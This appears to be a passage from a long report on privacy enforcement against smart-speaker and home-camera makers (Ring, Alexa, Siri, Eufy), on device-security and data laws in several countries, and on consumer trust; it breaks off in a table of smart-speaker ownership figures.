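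The FTC's order against Ring placed many more requirements on the company's conduct. Ring had to pay $5.8 million, set up a privacy and security programme, and set new limits on who could watch customers' videos and why. It had to require multi-factor login for employees' and customers' accounts. Ring also had to tell customers about the case and report unauthorised access to the FTC.

Ring had adopted some of these protections before the order, including two-step login for customers, but the order made them much harder to abandon. FTC orders of this kind commonly last 20 years, and a company that breaks one can face penalties without the FTC having to show that the underlying practice was unfair.

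Ring had learned of its employees' spying by chance, from colleagues and a whistleblower, and customers had little prospect of hearing about it from Ring. The order requires Ring to report similar incidents to the regulator. Ring can report only the intrusions it notices, so this duty depends on the monitoring that the rest of the programme requires.

In April 2024 the FTC began sending refunds to people who had owned certain Ring devices, such as indoor cameras, during periods when unauthorised users may have had access to customers' videos. It sent 117,044 PayPal payments totalling more than $5.6 million, an average of about $48. Recipients did not have to show that somebody had watched them. The number of payments was more than twice the number of accounts the FTC said hackers had entered (55,000), which makes sense because employees could also open videos of customers whose passwords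 were safe.

The average Ring refund was about six times the Siri payment for someone with one device. The refunds went only to Ring customers, so a babysitter or visiting grandparent whom an employee had watched on a customer's camera received no payment.

### Children's recordings on Alexa

The Department of Justice filed the Alexa case against Amazon on the FTC's behalf, and the FTC announced it on the same day as the Ring case. Amazon had offered Alexa products for children under 13 since May 2018. The government alleged that Amazon kept the children's voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and that even then it left transcripts in some of its databases.

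The complaint also covered adults. Amazon had assured customers they could delete their voice recordings and the location data the Alexa app collected, but it kept some of this information for years. According to the FTC, Amazon discovered that it was not deleting location data as it should and repeatedly failed to fix the problem.

Amazon said it kept children's recordings so that Alexa could respond to commands, parents could review them and engineers could improve speech recognition. Parental review has some merit, since a parent might want to know what a child has been asking or keep the recordings for sentimental reasons. But it supports letting parents choose to keep recordings, and does not explain why Amazon kept transcripts after parents had asked it to delete the recordings.

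A federal court entered the order in July 2023. It imposes a $25 million penalty and requires Amazon to delete a child's profile after 18 months without use unless a parent asks to keep it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. Amazon must also honour deletion requests from parents and other users, explain its retention practices and run a privacy programme for location data.

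The 18-month rule covers cases where parents forget to use the delete button. A parent who has put the speaker in a cupboard is unlikely to open the Alexa app and clear the history. However, Amazon still keeps adults' recordings unless the customer chooses otherwise.

Families received no money from Amazon's penalty, but the company had to change how it treats their data. Google's settlement mainly gave customers money rather than changes in how the company treats their data.

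### Why regulators order companies to delete algorithms

Software trained on a recording retains what it learned even after the recording is deleted. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside a program so that it gets more of its examples right. The company can then erase the examples and keep the improved program. If the only penalty for using data unlawfully were having to delete it, a company could collect the data, train on it and lose very little when a regulator intervened.

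Algorithm deletion is meant to take away what a company gained by using data unlawfully. The order required Ring to delete customer videos and face data it had obtained before 2018, along with any work derived from them. The FTC specifically mentioned models and algorithms derived from videos Ring had unlawfully reviewed. To comply, Ring would have to find out which videos its staff had used, which models they had trained on those videos, and which later products used those models.

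Tracing which models the videos influenced is difficult without good records. Engineers often build a new model from an old one, or use an old model to label examples for a new one, and it is not obvious how far down such a chain the influence of the original videos still matters. The public also cannot check whether the company has complied properly, because both the videos and the models are inside the company.

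The FTC's deletion order probably hurt Ring much less in 2023 than it would have in 2018, when its products still depended on the early footage. By 2023 the videos were at least five years old, and Ring had had years to collect newer ones with clearer permission. It could also pay to replace a model that recognises people at a front door.

The Alexa order is milder. It prohibits Amazon from creating or improving any data product with location data and voice recordings that customers have asked it to delete. The FTC did not list the destruction of existing Alexa models among the order's terms, and Amazon currently tells customers that it may keep systems it trained on a recording before they deleted it. A parent who deletes a child's recordings can therefore stop Amazon from using them in future training, but can't undo their effect on models it has already trained.

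### New York's settlement over Eufy cameras

State attorneys general can bring similar cases, and New York's settled one more quickly. A little over two years after Paul Moore's tests cast doubt on the advertised encryption of Eufy cameras, their distributors agreed to pay $450,000 and improve the cameras' security.

The sum was small even compared with Ring's, but an investigator can test a promise of end-to-end encryption much more easily than a promise to respect customers' privacy, by checking whether the company can open the video. Ring's new encryption commitments are specific enough for a regulator to check in the same way.

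### Alexa owners and the people who live with them

Customers who sued Amazon over ordinary Alexa recordings have found it much harder to win than the FTC did. Some plaintiffs in their case, which began in June 2021, registered an Alexa device themselves, while others lived with one that somebody else had registered.

In July 2025 a judge in Seattle let the registered owners sue as a class under Washington's consumer protection law, according to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025). He refused to certify the others because they had no way to work out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person, and so could not calculate damages.

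On March 31, 2026, less than nine months after the owners' victory, Judge Robert Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed their claim in an *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). He found that Amazon had disclosed at registration that a device could wake by mistake. Since at least 2019, Amazon had also explained in its FAQs that it kept such recordings and that people reviewed a small sample of requests.

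Lasnik was willing to assume that Amazon had misled customers about its handling of accidental recordings before those explanations appeared, and about its promise to delete recordings on request. The owners still lost because they could not connect either one to a loss of their own. No reviewer had listened to an accidental recording from any of their accounts, and none of the owners claimed to have tried to delete a recording. They also offered no evidence that they had read the statements they called misleading.

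This test is hard for privacy plaintiffs to meet because few people read a speaker's terms before plugging it in. That makes enforcement by regulators important. The government obtained $25 million and duties governing Amazon's deletion practices, while a judge dismissed the customers' claim despite being willing to assume that Amazon had broken its promise to delete recordings.

The people who had not registered a device did better. Lasnik allowed three of them, from Washington, Florida and Maryland, to continue with individual wiretap claims over accidental recordings. Amazon argued that the person who set up the speaker had accepted the company's terms for everyone who used it. Lasnik disagreed, writing that simply using an appliance somebody else bought does not imply awareness of the contract that comes with it.

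The judge did dismiss the claim of a fourth person, Michael McNealy. McNealy had bought the first Alexa device together with his wife, let her act for him on anything electronic and asked her to set up particular features. The judge concluded that she had registered it for both of them. Lorlie Tesoriero's claim survived because her husband had bought and set up theirs, apparently without involving her.

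Tesoriero's claim under Washington law covers only recordings from before the lawsuit. The judge reasoned that once she had sued over accidental recordings, she knew they could happen, and that she consented to them by continuing to live with the device. This reasoning is sound under the Washington precedent he followed, but it puts people in an awkward position. To keep a state claim over later recordings, Tesoriero would have had to move out of the speaker's hearing or get her husband to unplug it. The judge set no such cut-off for her federal claim.

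Lasnik similarly distinguished commands from accidental recordings. He reasoned that a person who asks Alexa for the weather implicitly consents to being recorded, because the device has to record the question, whereas a couple talking over dinner are not using any technology. Amazon replied that many accidental recordings are too short or garbled to count as conversations. Lasnik thought this argument had some merit and concluded that someone would have to review the recordings one by one.

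The lawsuit also produced better evidence of how often Alexa wakes by mistake in real homes. The plaintiffs cited evidence of one to three accidental activations per device each month, and hundreds of millions in total. An Alexa device checks for its wake word about 2.4 million times a month and wrongly detects it about once in a million checks. That rate is far lower than the one Schönherr and colleagues measured by playing television to speakers all day, which is expected because homes are sometimes quiet.

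Lasnik also noted that about 1% of Alexa recordings were accidental. About 15% of the Google Assistant clips that VRT obtained were accidental. The two companies' products differ, but a gap this large supports the suspicion that reviewers heard a disproportionate number of accidental recordings. Amazon staff internally described false activations as "exceedingly rare," but the company declined to tell the public even that they were "very rare," because most owners would eventually experience one.

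The owners have asked Lasnik to reinstate their class claim. Amazon opposed the request on May 15, 2026, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

### Voiceprints in Illinois

The largest potential liability comes from an Illinois law that lets people recover damages without proving a loss. A company that collects voiceprints in the state must get written consent and explain in writing why it wants them and how long it will keep them. Damages are $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one.

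Illinois residents accuse Amazon of skipping these steps for Alexa's Voice ID, which Amazon denies. On November 6, 2025, a federal judge certified a class of everyone in the state for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since June 27, 2014. Amazon acknowledged that about 1.18 million Alexa users met this definition, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2025).

Assuming one violation per person, damages could reach $1.18 billion if Amazon was negligent and $5.9 billion if it was reckless. No court has found Amazon liable, and a settlement would almost certainly be far lower. Even the negligence figure, which covers residents of only one state, is more than 12 times what Apple paid over Siri.

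The case suits a class action because Amazon's own records show whose voices it measured, and the statute sets the damages. In the Seattle case, people who lived with somebody else's Alexa would have had to search years of recordings for their own voices and then put a value on each.

On March 13, 2026, the appeals court turned down Amazon's attempt to appeal the class certification. *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025) describes a first mediation in February 2026 that produced no settlement. The parties scheduled another for October 29, with a report to the court due a week later. The case had not settled as of October 7, more than seven years after it began.

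Apple faces a similar case over Siri. On January 29, 2026, a court certified a class of Illinois residents whose voiceprints Apple had allegedly computed since September 2014, according to the law firm Pashman Stein Walder Hayden. Apple argues that the law does not apply to what Siri does with a voice, and its request to end the case on that ground was still pending.

### Faces at the front door

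Ring's Familiar Faces and the similar feature on Nest cameras work roughly like Voice ID, but with faces. Software finds a face in the picture, converts it into a list of numbers called a faceprint, and compares it with the faceprints of people the owner has already named. If two are close enough, the alert includes the visitor's name.

Facial recognition software cannot tell that a courier is a stranger without measuring the courier's face. If an owner turns it on to recognise five relatives, it also checks everyone else who comes to the door against those five faces. How much this matters depends partly on whether the system discards a stranger's faceprint immediately or stores it in case the person returns.

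A Virginia man sued Amazon over Ring's face detection, and other Virginia residents have brought a proposed class action against Google in California. They allege that Nest cameras and doorbells scan passers-by and store their faceprints without consent, according to Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*.

Bystanders never accepted any terms, which gives them one clear legal advantage over customers. A company cannot easily argue that a person walking past a house agreed to its privacy policy. Lasnik rejected that argument even for people who lived with an Alexa device and talked to it, and a pedestrian's connection to a doorbell is much weaker.

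Passers-by also face obstacles that customers do not. The Illinois statute protects people in Illinois, so plaintiffs from Virginia need another legal basis. Passers-by may not know which cameras measured their faces, and the company may not know who they are, which makes it hard to define a class or notify its members. The companies can also argue that the owner is responsible, because the owner chose to turn the feature on and Google tells owners to get visitors' consent where local law requires it. This defence is weaker because owners have no realistic way of asking for that consent.

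### The cases compared

| Case | Conduct | Time taken | Money | Required changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri class settlement | Accidental recordings | 6½ years from The Guardian's report to the first payments | $95 million, or $8.02 a device | Confirm deletion of recordings from before October 2019, and explain the opt-in |
| Google Assistant class settlement | Accidental recordings and outside reviewers | 7 years from lawsuit to final approval | $68 million, with $18 to $56 expected for buyers and $2 to $10 for the privacy group | None |
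| FTC order against Ring | Employees' access to video and weak login security | 4½ years from the first news reports to the order | $5.8 million, with refunds averaging about $48 | Delete early videos and the models built on them, limit human review, require multi-factor login, report incidents |
| FTC order on Alexa | Children's recordings and failed deletion | 5 years from the earliest alleged violations to the order | $25 million penalty, none of it for customers | Delete unused child profiles, honour deletion requests, stop training on data that customers asked to delete |
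| New York settlement over Eufy | Unprotected streams and false encryption claims | 2 years from Moore's tests to the settlement | $450,000 | Improve camera security |
| Alexa recordings lawsuit | Accidental recordings | Pending since June 2021 | None so far | None so far |
| Illinois voiceprint lawsuit against Amazon | Voiceprints without written consent | In federal court since July 2019, unresolved as of October 7, 2026 | Up to $1,000 or $5,000 a violation if Amazon loses | None so far |
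| Illinois voiceprint lawsuit against Apple | Voiceprints without written consent | Class certified in January 2026 | Plaintiffs seek $1,000 to $5,000 each | None so far |
| Face recognition lawsuits against Amazon and Google | Faceprints of bystanders | Began in 2026 | None so far | None so far |

### Whether any of this deters

The five resolved cases cost the companies about $194 million in all. Apple's $95 million settlement equaled roughly two hours of its revenue in its 2024 financial year, which was about $391 billion. Amazon's $25 million penalty equaled about 23 minutes of its 2023 revenue. A company of this size is unlikely to redesign a product to avoid such a sum, particularly if it pays only years after the product goes on sale.

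The same companies have paid far more when customers could point to a charge or a purchase. Amazon settled with the FTC for $2.5 billion, 100 times the Alexa penalty, over how it signed people up for Prime and how hard it made cancelling (Levine, 2026, *FTC Amazon Prime Settlement*). Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million because new AI features for Siri arrived late, according to MacRumors (2026). Claimants in that case can expect at least $25 a device, compared with $8.02 for people who swore that Siri had recorded them by accident.

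The comparison is not quite fair, because an unwanted subscription has a price, unlike an overheard conversation. But a company's managers can still learn from it which mistakes are expensive.

Settlement sums also understate the burden of a lawsuit, because companies have to hand over internal documents and may well mind the resulting publicity more than a payment of $8 a device. Amazon's figures on false activations came out this way. Amazon resisted some of the disclosure, and Law360 reported that in September 2024 the judge ordered it to return documents it had taken back from the plaintiffs and scolded it for improperly claiming that they were confidential legal advice.

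The timing suggests that publicity did more than the law to stop the original practices. Apple and Google restricted human review within weeks of the press reports in 2019, and Ring made two-step login compulsory about two months after the break-ins became news. The settlements and orders came years later. The companies may have moved quickly because they expected lawsuits, since customers sued Google within the month, but reporters were asking questions before the suits were filed.

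The FTC's orders added lasting obligations. Ring has to maintain its safeguards and report its failures long after press coverage has ended. But the orders do little about products that did not exist when the agency wrote them. The Alexa order did not prevent Amazon from withdrawing the option to keep audio out of the cloud, and Ring, which had to delete its old face data in 2023, later introduced Familiar Faces.

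Ring left Illinois out when it launched Familiar Faces. This is the best evidence that a privacy law can change a product before it reaches customers.

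## Security and data laws for connected home devices

The Illinois law on faceprints is one of a growing number of rules that companies must follow even if no incident has occurred. Some cover the security of the device and others cover the recordings it makes. Labelling schemes are also meant to help shoppers identify well-protected products.

### Passwords and update dates

In 2018 California passed the first American law on the security of connected devices. Since January 1, 2020, anyone who makes such a device for sale in the state has had to give it "reasonable" security features, suited to what it does and what information it collects. The law spells out only one of them, for devices that people can log in to from outside the home network. Such a device meets the standard if it has its own factory password or makes the owner set a new one before first use. The state attorney general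 and local government lawyers can sue over violations, but customers cannot. Unlike in Illinois, a manufacturer cannot work out what a violation would cost, because the law sets no fine of its own.

The United Kingdom's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 is more specific. Its detailed rules took effect on April 29, 2024, and give manufacturers three duties:

- Each device must have a unique password or let the owner choose one. Factory passwords may not follow an obvious pattern, such as counting upwards.
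- The company must publish a contact for people who find security flaws, and say when they can expect a reply.
- It must state how long it will supply security updates.

Importers and shops may not sell a device without a statement that it complies. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus £20,000 for each day a violation continues. The act sets no minimum period for updates, so a company that clearly promises only six months of them still obeys the law.

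Australia copied these three duties in rules that took effect on March 4, 2026. Its government can order a company to fix a product, stop selling it or recall it, and can publicly name a company that ignores a recall notice.

### Europe's radio rules

The European Union started with a law on radio equipment, which covers nearly every smart speaker and home camera because they use Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2022) put into effect three requirements in that law that had not yet applied. Devices that can connect to the internet must not harm networks, must protect the user's privacy if they handle personal data, and must guard against fraud if they can transfer money. Baby monitors, connected toys and wearable devices must protect privacy even if they never go online.

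The EU postponed the compliance deadline for manufacturers from August 2024 to August 1, 2025. National authorities enforce the rules and can order products off the market, and each country sets its own penalties. Northern Ireland, which follows EU rules on goods, enforces them through criminal offences, according to the UK government's guidance on the *Radio Equipment (Amendment) (Northern Ireland) Regulations 2025*.

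The requirements are broad, so companies usually follow the EN 18031 technical standards to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024* accepts these standards "with some restrictions". For example, if a product lets its owner use it without a password, the manufacturer cannot rely on the standards alone and needs an outside body to assess the product.

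These requirements will apply for little more than two years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals them from December 11, 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act takes over. Authorities can still act against devices sold under the old rules after that date.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and its 24-hour clock

The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost all hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. Its reporting duties took effect first, as scheduled, on September 11, 2026. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened the reporting website the same day (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

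ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) defines two kinds of event that manufacturers must report: flaws that an attacker is known to be using, and severe incidents, such as those that compromise the confidentiality of a product's data. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a camera maker that learns intruders are using a flaw to watch its customers must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

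The report goes to a national incident response team, which normally passes it to its counterparts in every EU country where the product is available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. These duties apply to products already in people's homes as well as new ones. A company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

When Wyze showed customers pictures from other people's cameras, no attacker was involved, but the fault plainly broke confidentiality. A company that did this to European customers today would probably have to report it as a severe incident. The reporting duty is less clear for the flaw in Shark vacuums. The researcher tokay0 tested it on his own machines and nobody is known to have abused it, so SharkNinja might not have had to report it during the months before it issued a fix. Tokay0 could not have reported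 it through the new website either, because, according to Markovic, voluntary reports will come only in a later phase.

The rest of the act applies from December 11, 2027. Products will need secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and, in most cases, at least five years of security updates. They must collect only the data they need and let users permanently delete it. The act also covers cloud software that the manufacturer provides and the product needs to work, the kind of software in which the Wyze and Shark faults occurred. It classes home voice assistants, security cameras, smart locks and baby monitors as "important" products, whose makers need an outside assessment unless they follow recognised standards.

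### Rules for the recordings

A device can meet all of these security rules and still send a private conversation to a contractor. In Europe, the GDPR is the main protection against this, and the EU's data protection authorities applied it to voice assistants in their 2021 guidelines.

Under the guidelines, a company needs no extra consent to use a recording to carry out a person's request, because that is the service the person asked for. It generally needs consent to train software on the recording, because that is a different purpose. Recognising a person by voice requires explicit consent. If a company discovers that it has recorded somebody by accident, it must delete the recording unless it has a valid legal reason to keep it. Companies must also inform everyone whose voice the device may process, including guests and people it records by mistake.

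The guidelines show companies how regulators interpret the law, but are not law themselves. Under the GDPR, a company normally has a month to answer a deletion request, and serious violations can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, gives people access to the data from their connected products. Owners and renters can ask the company that holds the data for a free copy or have it sent to another business. Products that went on sale after September 12, 2026 must make the data directly available where this is technically feasible. The Act also covers voice assistants when they interact with connected products. Member states set the penalties, and data protection authorities can impose fines as large as those under the GDPR where personal data is involved.

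A household could use this right to move a thermostat's history to a rival service. The right may not cover camera footage, because the act's introductory text excludes content that users record. Wider access can also put other people in the home at risk. A smart lock's log shows when everyone came and went, and the person entitled to request it may be someone the others want to avoid. The act therefore allows the company to hand over other people's personal data only if the GDPR provides a legal basis.

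The United States has no law this broad, but it has tightened its privacy rules for children. The FTC amended the children's privacy rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule now forbids companies to keep a child's information indefinitely and requires a written policy with a date for deleting it. It counts voiceprints and face templates as personal information. A company needs separate permission from a parent before it shares a child's data with a third party, unless the service depends on sharing it. The FTC said that sharing data to train AI does not qualify for that exception.

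The rule also lets a company record a child's question or request to an assistant without a parent's consent if it uses the audio only to respond and deletes it immediately afterwards. The company loses this exception if it keeps the recording to improve its speech recognition. The FTC's maximum penalty in 2025 is $53,088 per violation. Amazon's earlier penalty over children's Alexa recordings would equal the maximum for fewer than 500 violations at that rate.

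### A label that no product carries

The White House announced the US Cyber Trust Mark in July 2023 as a voluntary shield-shaped logo for secure household devices, similar to the Energy Star label for efficient appliances. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted the label's rules in March 2024. As of December 2026, no product carries the label, though it was supposed to be in shops by now.

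The FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) describes two steps for earning the Cyber Trust Mark. First, an accredited laboratory, which could belong to the manufacturer, would test the product and write a report. The manufacturer would then apply to an approved label administrator, which would check the report and certify the product. The criteria come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and include strong, unique default passwords, data protection, software updates and the ability to detect incidents, according to The Record's *FCC adopts voluntary 'Cyber Trust Mark' labeling rule for IoT devices* (2024). A code on the packaging would link to details such as how long the product will receive updates.

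UL, a US safety-testing company, withdrew as the programme's lead administrator in December 2025, partly because the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, was concerned about its ties to China. In April 2026, the FCC replaced it with the ioXt Alliance, an industry group. The law firm Wiley describes these changes in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026). Commissioner Olivia Trusty, who now leads the work, wants labels on products in 2027, but the FCC has not yet settled the detailed security requirements or the tests.

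On November 23, 2026, the FCC published questions about how to run the Cyber Trust Mark labeling program, including the label's design, checks on products already on sale and the handling of complaints (Geller, 2026, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*). Manufacturers would have to renew their certification every three years. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, home cameras and children's products, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). Comments are due by December 23.

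Singapore launched its four-level labelling scheme in October 2020 and has kept it easy to join. For the first two levels, the manufacturer declares that the product meets basic requirements, such as unique passwords and updates, and that it was designed with security in mind. The third level adds laboratory analysis of the software, and at the fourth, professional testers also try to break in. The scheme is voluntary for most products but compulsory for Wi-Fi routers, and a label lasts up to three years. Finland, Germany and South Korea recognise it.

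The FCC wanted a single mark that always meant someone had tested the product, while Singapore's label shows how much testing a product has had. A one-star label on a camera in Singapore is weaker evidence of security than an American label would be, but shoppers there have had labels to consult for six years.

China is following the graded model. In November 2026 its internet regulator proposed labels of one to three stars for smart speakers, smart locks and children's watches, the news agency Xinhua (2026) reported. Each label would name the testing laboratory and show an expiry date. Comments on the proposal close on December 20.

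### Cost and conflicting rules

Manufacturers had two main complaints about these rules, that compliance costs too much and that every government asks for something different.

The argument over cost was sharpest in the FCC's proceeding. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents US electronics companies, wanted manufacturers to sign a licence agreement with the FCC and then certify their own products. Another industry group warned that retesting a product would add the cost and delay that self-certification was meant to avoid. Consumer Reports also supported self-certification, calling it efficient and affordable. Manufacturers can ignore a voluntary label, so if testing is expensive, shoppers may find the label only on a few premium models.

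The FCC cited the history of Energy Star in response. In 2010, when that programme relied mainly on manufacturers' own claims, government investigators submitted fake products and got many of them approved, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. Energy Star now requires outside certification. The FCC expected competition between laboratories to keep fees reasonable.

Some of the advice in favour of outside testing came from companies that sell it, including UL Solutions and the German firm TÜV SÜD. That is a reason to scrutinise testing fees, but the fake clock is good evidence regardless of who cites it. Eufy's cameras also lacked the encryption the company had advertised, which showed its customers that a manufacturer's claims can be unreliable.

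The Cyber Resilience Act will cost far more than a voluntary scheme because companies cannot opt out. When the European Commission proposed it in 2022, it estimated that compliance would cost about €29 billion in total and that fewer cyber incidents would save €180 billion to €290 billion a year. The savings are harder to estimate because they depend on attacks that may never happen. Small companies cannot be fined for missing the act's 24-hour reporting deadline.

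Large companies also face some avoidable paperwork. The EU's reporting website launched in English only, and companies must type each notification into a form because their systems cannot yet submit reports automatically. A company that picks the wrong country's response team may have to start again.

The complaint about conflicting rules is partly justified. A camera maker that redesigned its products for Europe's radio rules in 2025 must check them against another law by the end of 2027. In the United States, the FCC declined to override state laws or to protect companies that use its security label from lawsuits. Wiley warns that a manufacturer must therefore weigh the label's marketing value against the risk of making a promise about security, which the owner of a hacked camera could cite in court.

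Governments have passed separate laws but aligned some of their requirements. The British and Australian duties are nearly identical and, like Singapore's label, draw on the same European technical standard. The Commission said it adopted its radio rules partly to keep national laws from diverging, and it is repealing those rules so that companies do not have to meet two sets of requirements at once. A product with a unique password, a contact for security researchers and a published update period meets the basic requirements of several governments.

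### The rules against five failures

The table shows how well each rule addresses five failures that customers have experienced. "Yes" means the rule forbids the failure or requires something that would probably have prevented it. "Partly" means the rule covers only some cases or leaves much to the company's discretion.

| Rule | Reused passwords | Insider viewing | Undisclosed human review | Ignored deletion requests | Recording of bystanders |
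|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California device law | No | No | No | No | No |
| UK and Australian device rules | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU radio-equipment rules | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| GDPR and the voice-assistant guidelines | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| EU Data Act | No | No | No | No | Partly |
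| US children's privacy rule | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, for children | No |
| US Cyber Trust Mark, not yet in use | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Singapore's label | Partly | No | No | No | No |

The password laws do little to prevent attacks like those on Ring, because the intruders relied on customers' reused passwords and all three countries' laws let owners choose their own. The laws would not necessarily have protected the South Korean cameras either, since a device that makes its owner set a password can still accept "1111". Limits on repeated guesses, which the European standards include, help more. None of the rules in the table expressly requires two-step login, which Ring eventually adopted.

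Device security laws mostly don't cover employees who watch customers' video, because they focus on making manufacturers protect devices against outsiders. The Cyber Resilience Act goes a little further by requiring products to limit the data they collect and to record who gains access to it. The GDPR addresses employee access directly. Under it, a European company would find it very hard to justify letting every employee open every customer's video, as Ring did until 2017.

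The GDPR also has the clearest rules on human review and deletion, but enforcement has been much weaker than the requirements in the table suggest. The law had been in force for more than a year when VRT found Google's contractors listening to Dutch-language recordings, and no fine followed Hamburg's three-month pause.

Bystanders, such as guests and couriers, have the least protection. The EU's radio equipment rules cover only the privacy "of the user and of the subscriber". The GDPR does protect bystanders, but it exempts purely household activities. The EU's highest court decided in 2014 that a home camera filming the public street falls outside the household exemption, so its owner has legal duties to passers-by. A guest recorded in the living room has a better claim against the company than against the host, because the exemption can cover the host but not the company.

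American adults also have weak protection. California and some other states give residents a right to have data deleted, but the federal rules in the table protect only children. An adult whose recordings a company keeps too long must still rely on the FTC to find the practice unfair or deceptive.

### Did the incidents cause the laws?

Most of the device laws originated before people learned that strangers were listening and watching, so that discovery cannot have been their original cause. California state senator Hannah-Beth Jackson introduced the state's bill in February 2017, more than a year before the Portland family's Echo sent out their conversation and two years before the stories about human review.

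An earlier attack had already alarmed governments. In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers by trying about 60 common factory passwords. It joined them into a botnet, a group of hijacked devices that an attacker controls together. That October, a botnet attack on the internet company Dyn cut off more than 80 websites, including Twitter and Netflix. The attack harmed websites and their users, and the cameras' owners might never have noticed it. The first requirement in the British and Australian rules, a ban on shared factory passwords, closely matches what would have stopped Mirai.

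Privacy in the home does appear in the legislative records, though often in connection with products other than home assistants. Jackson's bill was nicknamed the "Teddy Bears and Toasters" act, and an early version would have required devices to show when they were collecting information, but legislators removed that requirement. When the British government introduced its bill in November 2021, it cited intruders who had gained access to people's webcams and hackers who had stolen a casino's data through a connected fish tank.

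Toys also helped bring about Europe's radio rules. The Commission's explanatory memorandum in the Council of the European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 29.10.2021* (2021) describes the Norwegian Consumer Council's December 2016 tests of connected toys. The tests suggested that the toys did not properly protect children's privacy, and consumer groups across Europe called for action. The memorandum also lists smart cameras among other products at risk of hacking. This is the clearest link between a privacy problem in the home and one of the device laws, though it comes from consumer groups' tests of toys rather than a report of a family being spied on.

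The Cyber Resilience Act came from worries about business and national security. The Commission's 2022 proposal cited the WannaCry ransomware, which locked computers around the world in 2017, and an attack that spread through the US software company Kaseya. Home devices influenced details such as the list of important products. The Commission has also used them to present the law to the public. When the reporting duties began, it illustrated its announcement, *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026), with a photograph of a baby monitor.

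In its 2024 order, the FCC openly cited both privacy and national security, opening with criminals who are "invading people's privacy and threatening national security". But it described the threat mainly in terms of botnets, and it mentioned baby monitors as devices that attackers could recruit for one. It mentioned smart speakers because researchers had shown that electromagnetic interference could imitate sounds and activate them.

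The incidents had more influence on data rules. Europe's guidelines on voice assistants came two years after the disclosures about human review and deal with the same problems, including accidental recordings and the use of clips for training. Hamburg's regulator had offered to help write common rules after stopping Google's reviews. The disclosures probably influenced the guidelines, but the guidelines interpreted an existing law, the GDPR, which the EU had adopted in 2016 for reasons that had little to do with smart speakers.

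The Alexa case probably influenced the amended children's rule. In May 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's recordings indefinitely, and that December it proposed to ban indefinite retention explicitly. The agency had begun reviewing the rule in July 2019, so the case did not start the process, but it may well have shown the agency that the rule needed an explicit ban.

Incidents can also speed up a law that they did not inspire. Britain introduced a voluntary code on device security in October 2018, and manufacturers' slow response was one reason the government made its main points compulsory. News of hacked devices in nurseries and bedrooms must have helped ministers make their case, though nobody can say how much it sped up the law. The connection to the home is clearer in the FCC's latest question, where the agency proposes extra checks for baby monitors and cameras because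 of the harm hackers could do with them.

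## What consumers said and did afterwards

The Portland family unplugged their Alexa devices after their Echo sent a private conversation to an acquaintance, but few Americans seem to have done the same. The share of Americans who own a smart speaker rose from 23% in 2019 to 39% in 2026, and the share of adults with a video doorbell at home rose from 33% in July 2023 to 41% in April 2026. Yet most owners of connected devices told pollsters in both 2023 and 2026 that they were concerned about how much information the devices collect. Whether trust recovered therefore depends on whether it is judged by ownership or by stated concern.

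### Belief, disclosure and use

Trust can mean a belief that a company will behave well. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate statements about the company, and they often separate competence from good intentions. A customer might believe that Amazon can keep hackers out but doubt that it deletes recordings when asked. *Beyond Privacy Concerns* (Brown, 2023), a doctoral dissertation at Virginia Tech, found that participants gave the makers of voice assistants an average of 5.17 for competence and 4.05 for benevolence and integrity.

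Willingness to disclose is a decision about whether to share particular information. A researcher can ask people whether they would let a company train software on their voices, or play them a recording and ask whether they would delete it. Customers' actual settings would be better evidence, but companies seldom publish them.

Continued use is the easiest of these to count, but it is also the hardest to interpret because it doesn't necessarily reflect trust. A survey would count someone who distrusts Google but still asks its speaker for the weather every morning as an owner, along with someone who trusts Google but has put the speaker in a cupboard out of boredom.

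Smart-speaker use can fall even while ownership rises, as happened with podcasts. The share of weekly podcast listeners who used smart speakers to listen to podcasts fell from 31% in 2021 to 20% in 2025, according to Barrett Media's *How YouTube Propelled Smart TVs Past Smart Speakers* (2025). Ownership rose slightly over the same period. Barrett Media attributed the fall to people watching podcasts on YouTube on their televisions, an explanation unrelated to privacy. Neither a fall in use nor a rise in ownership is enough to show how trust changed.

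### Smart speakers

The longest run of ownership figures comes from Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial* (2026), an annual survey of Americans aged 12 and over.

| Year | Own a smart speaker | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | |
| 2018 | 18% | +11 |
| 2019 | 23% | +5 |
| 2020 | 27% | +4 |
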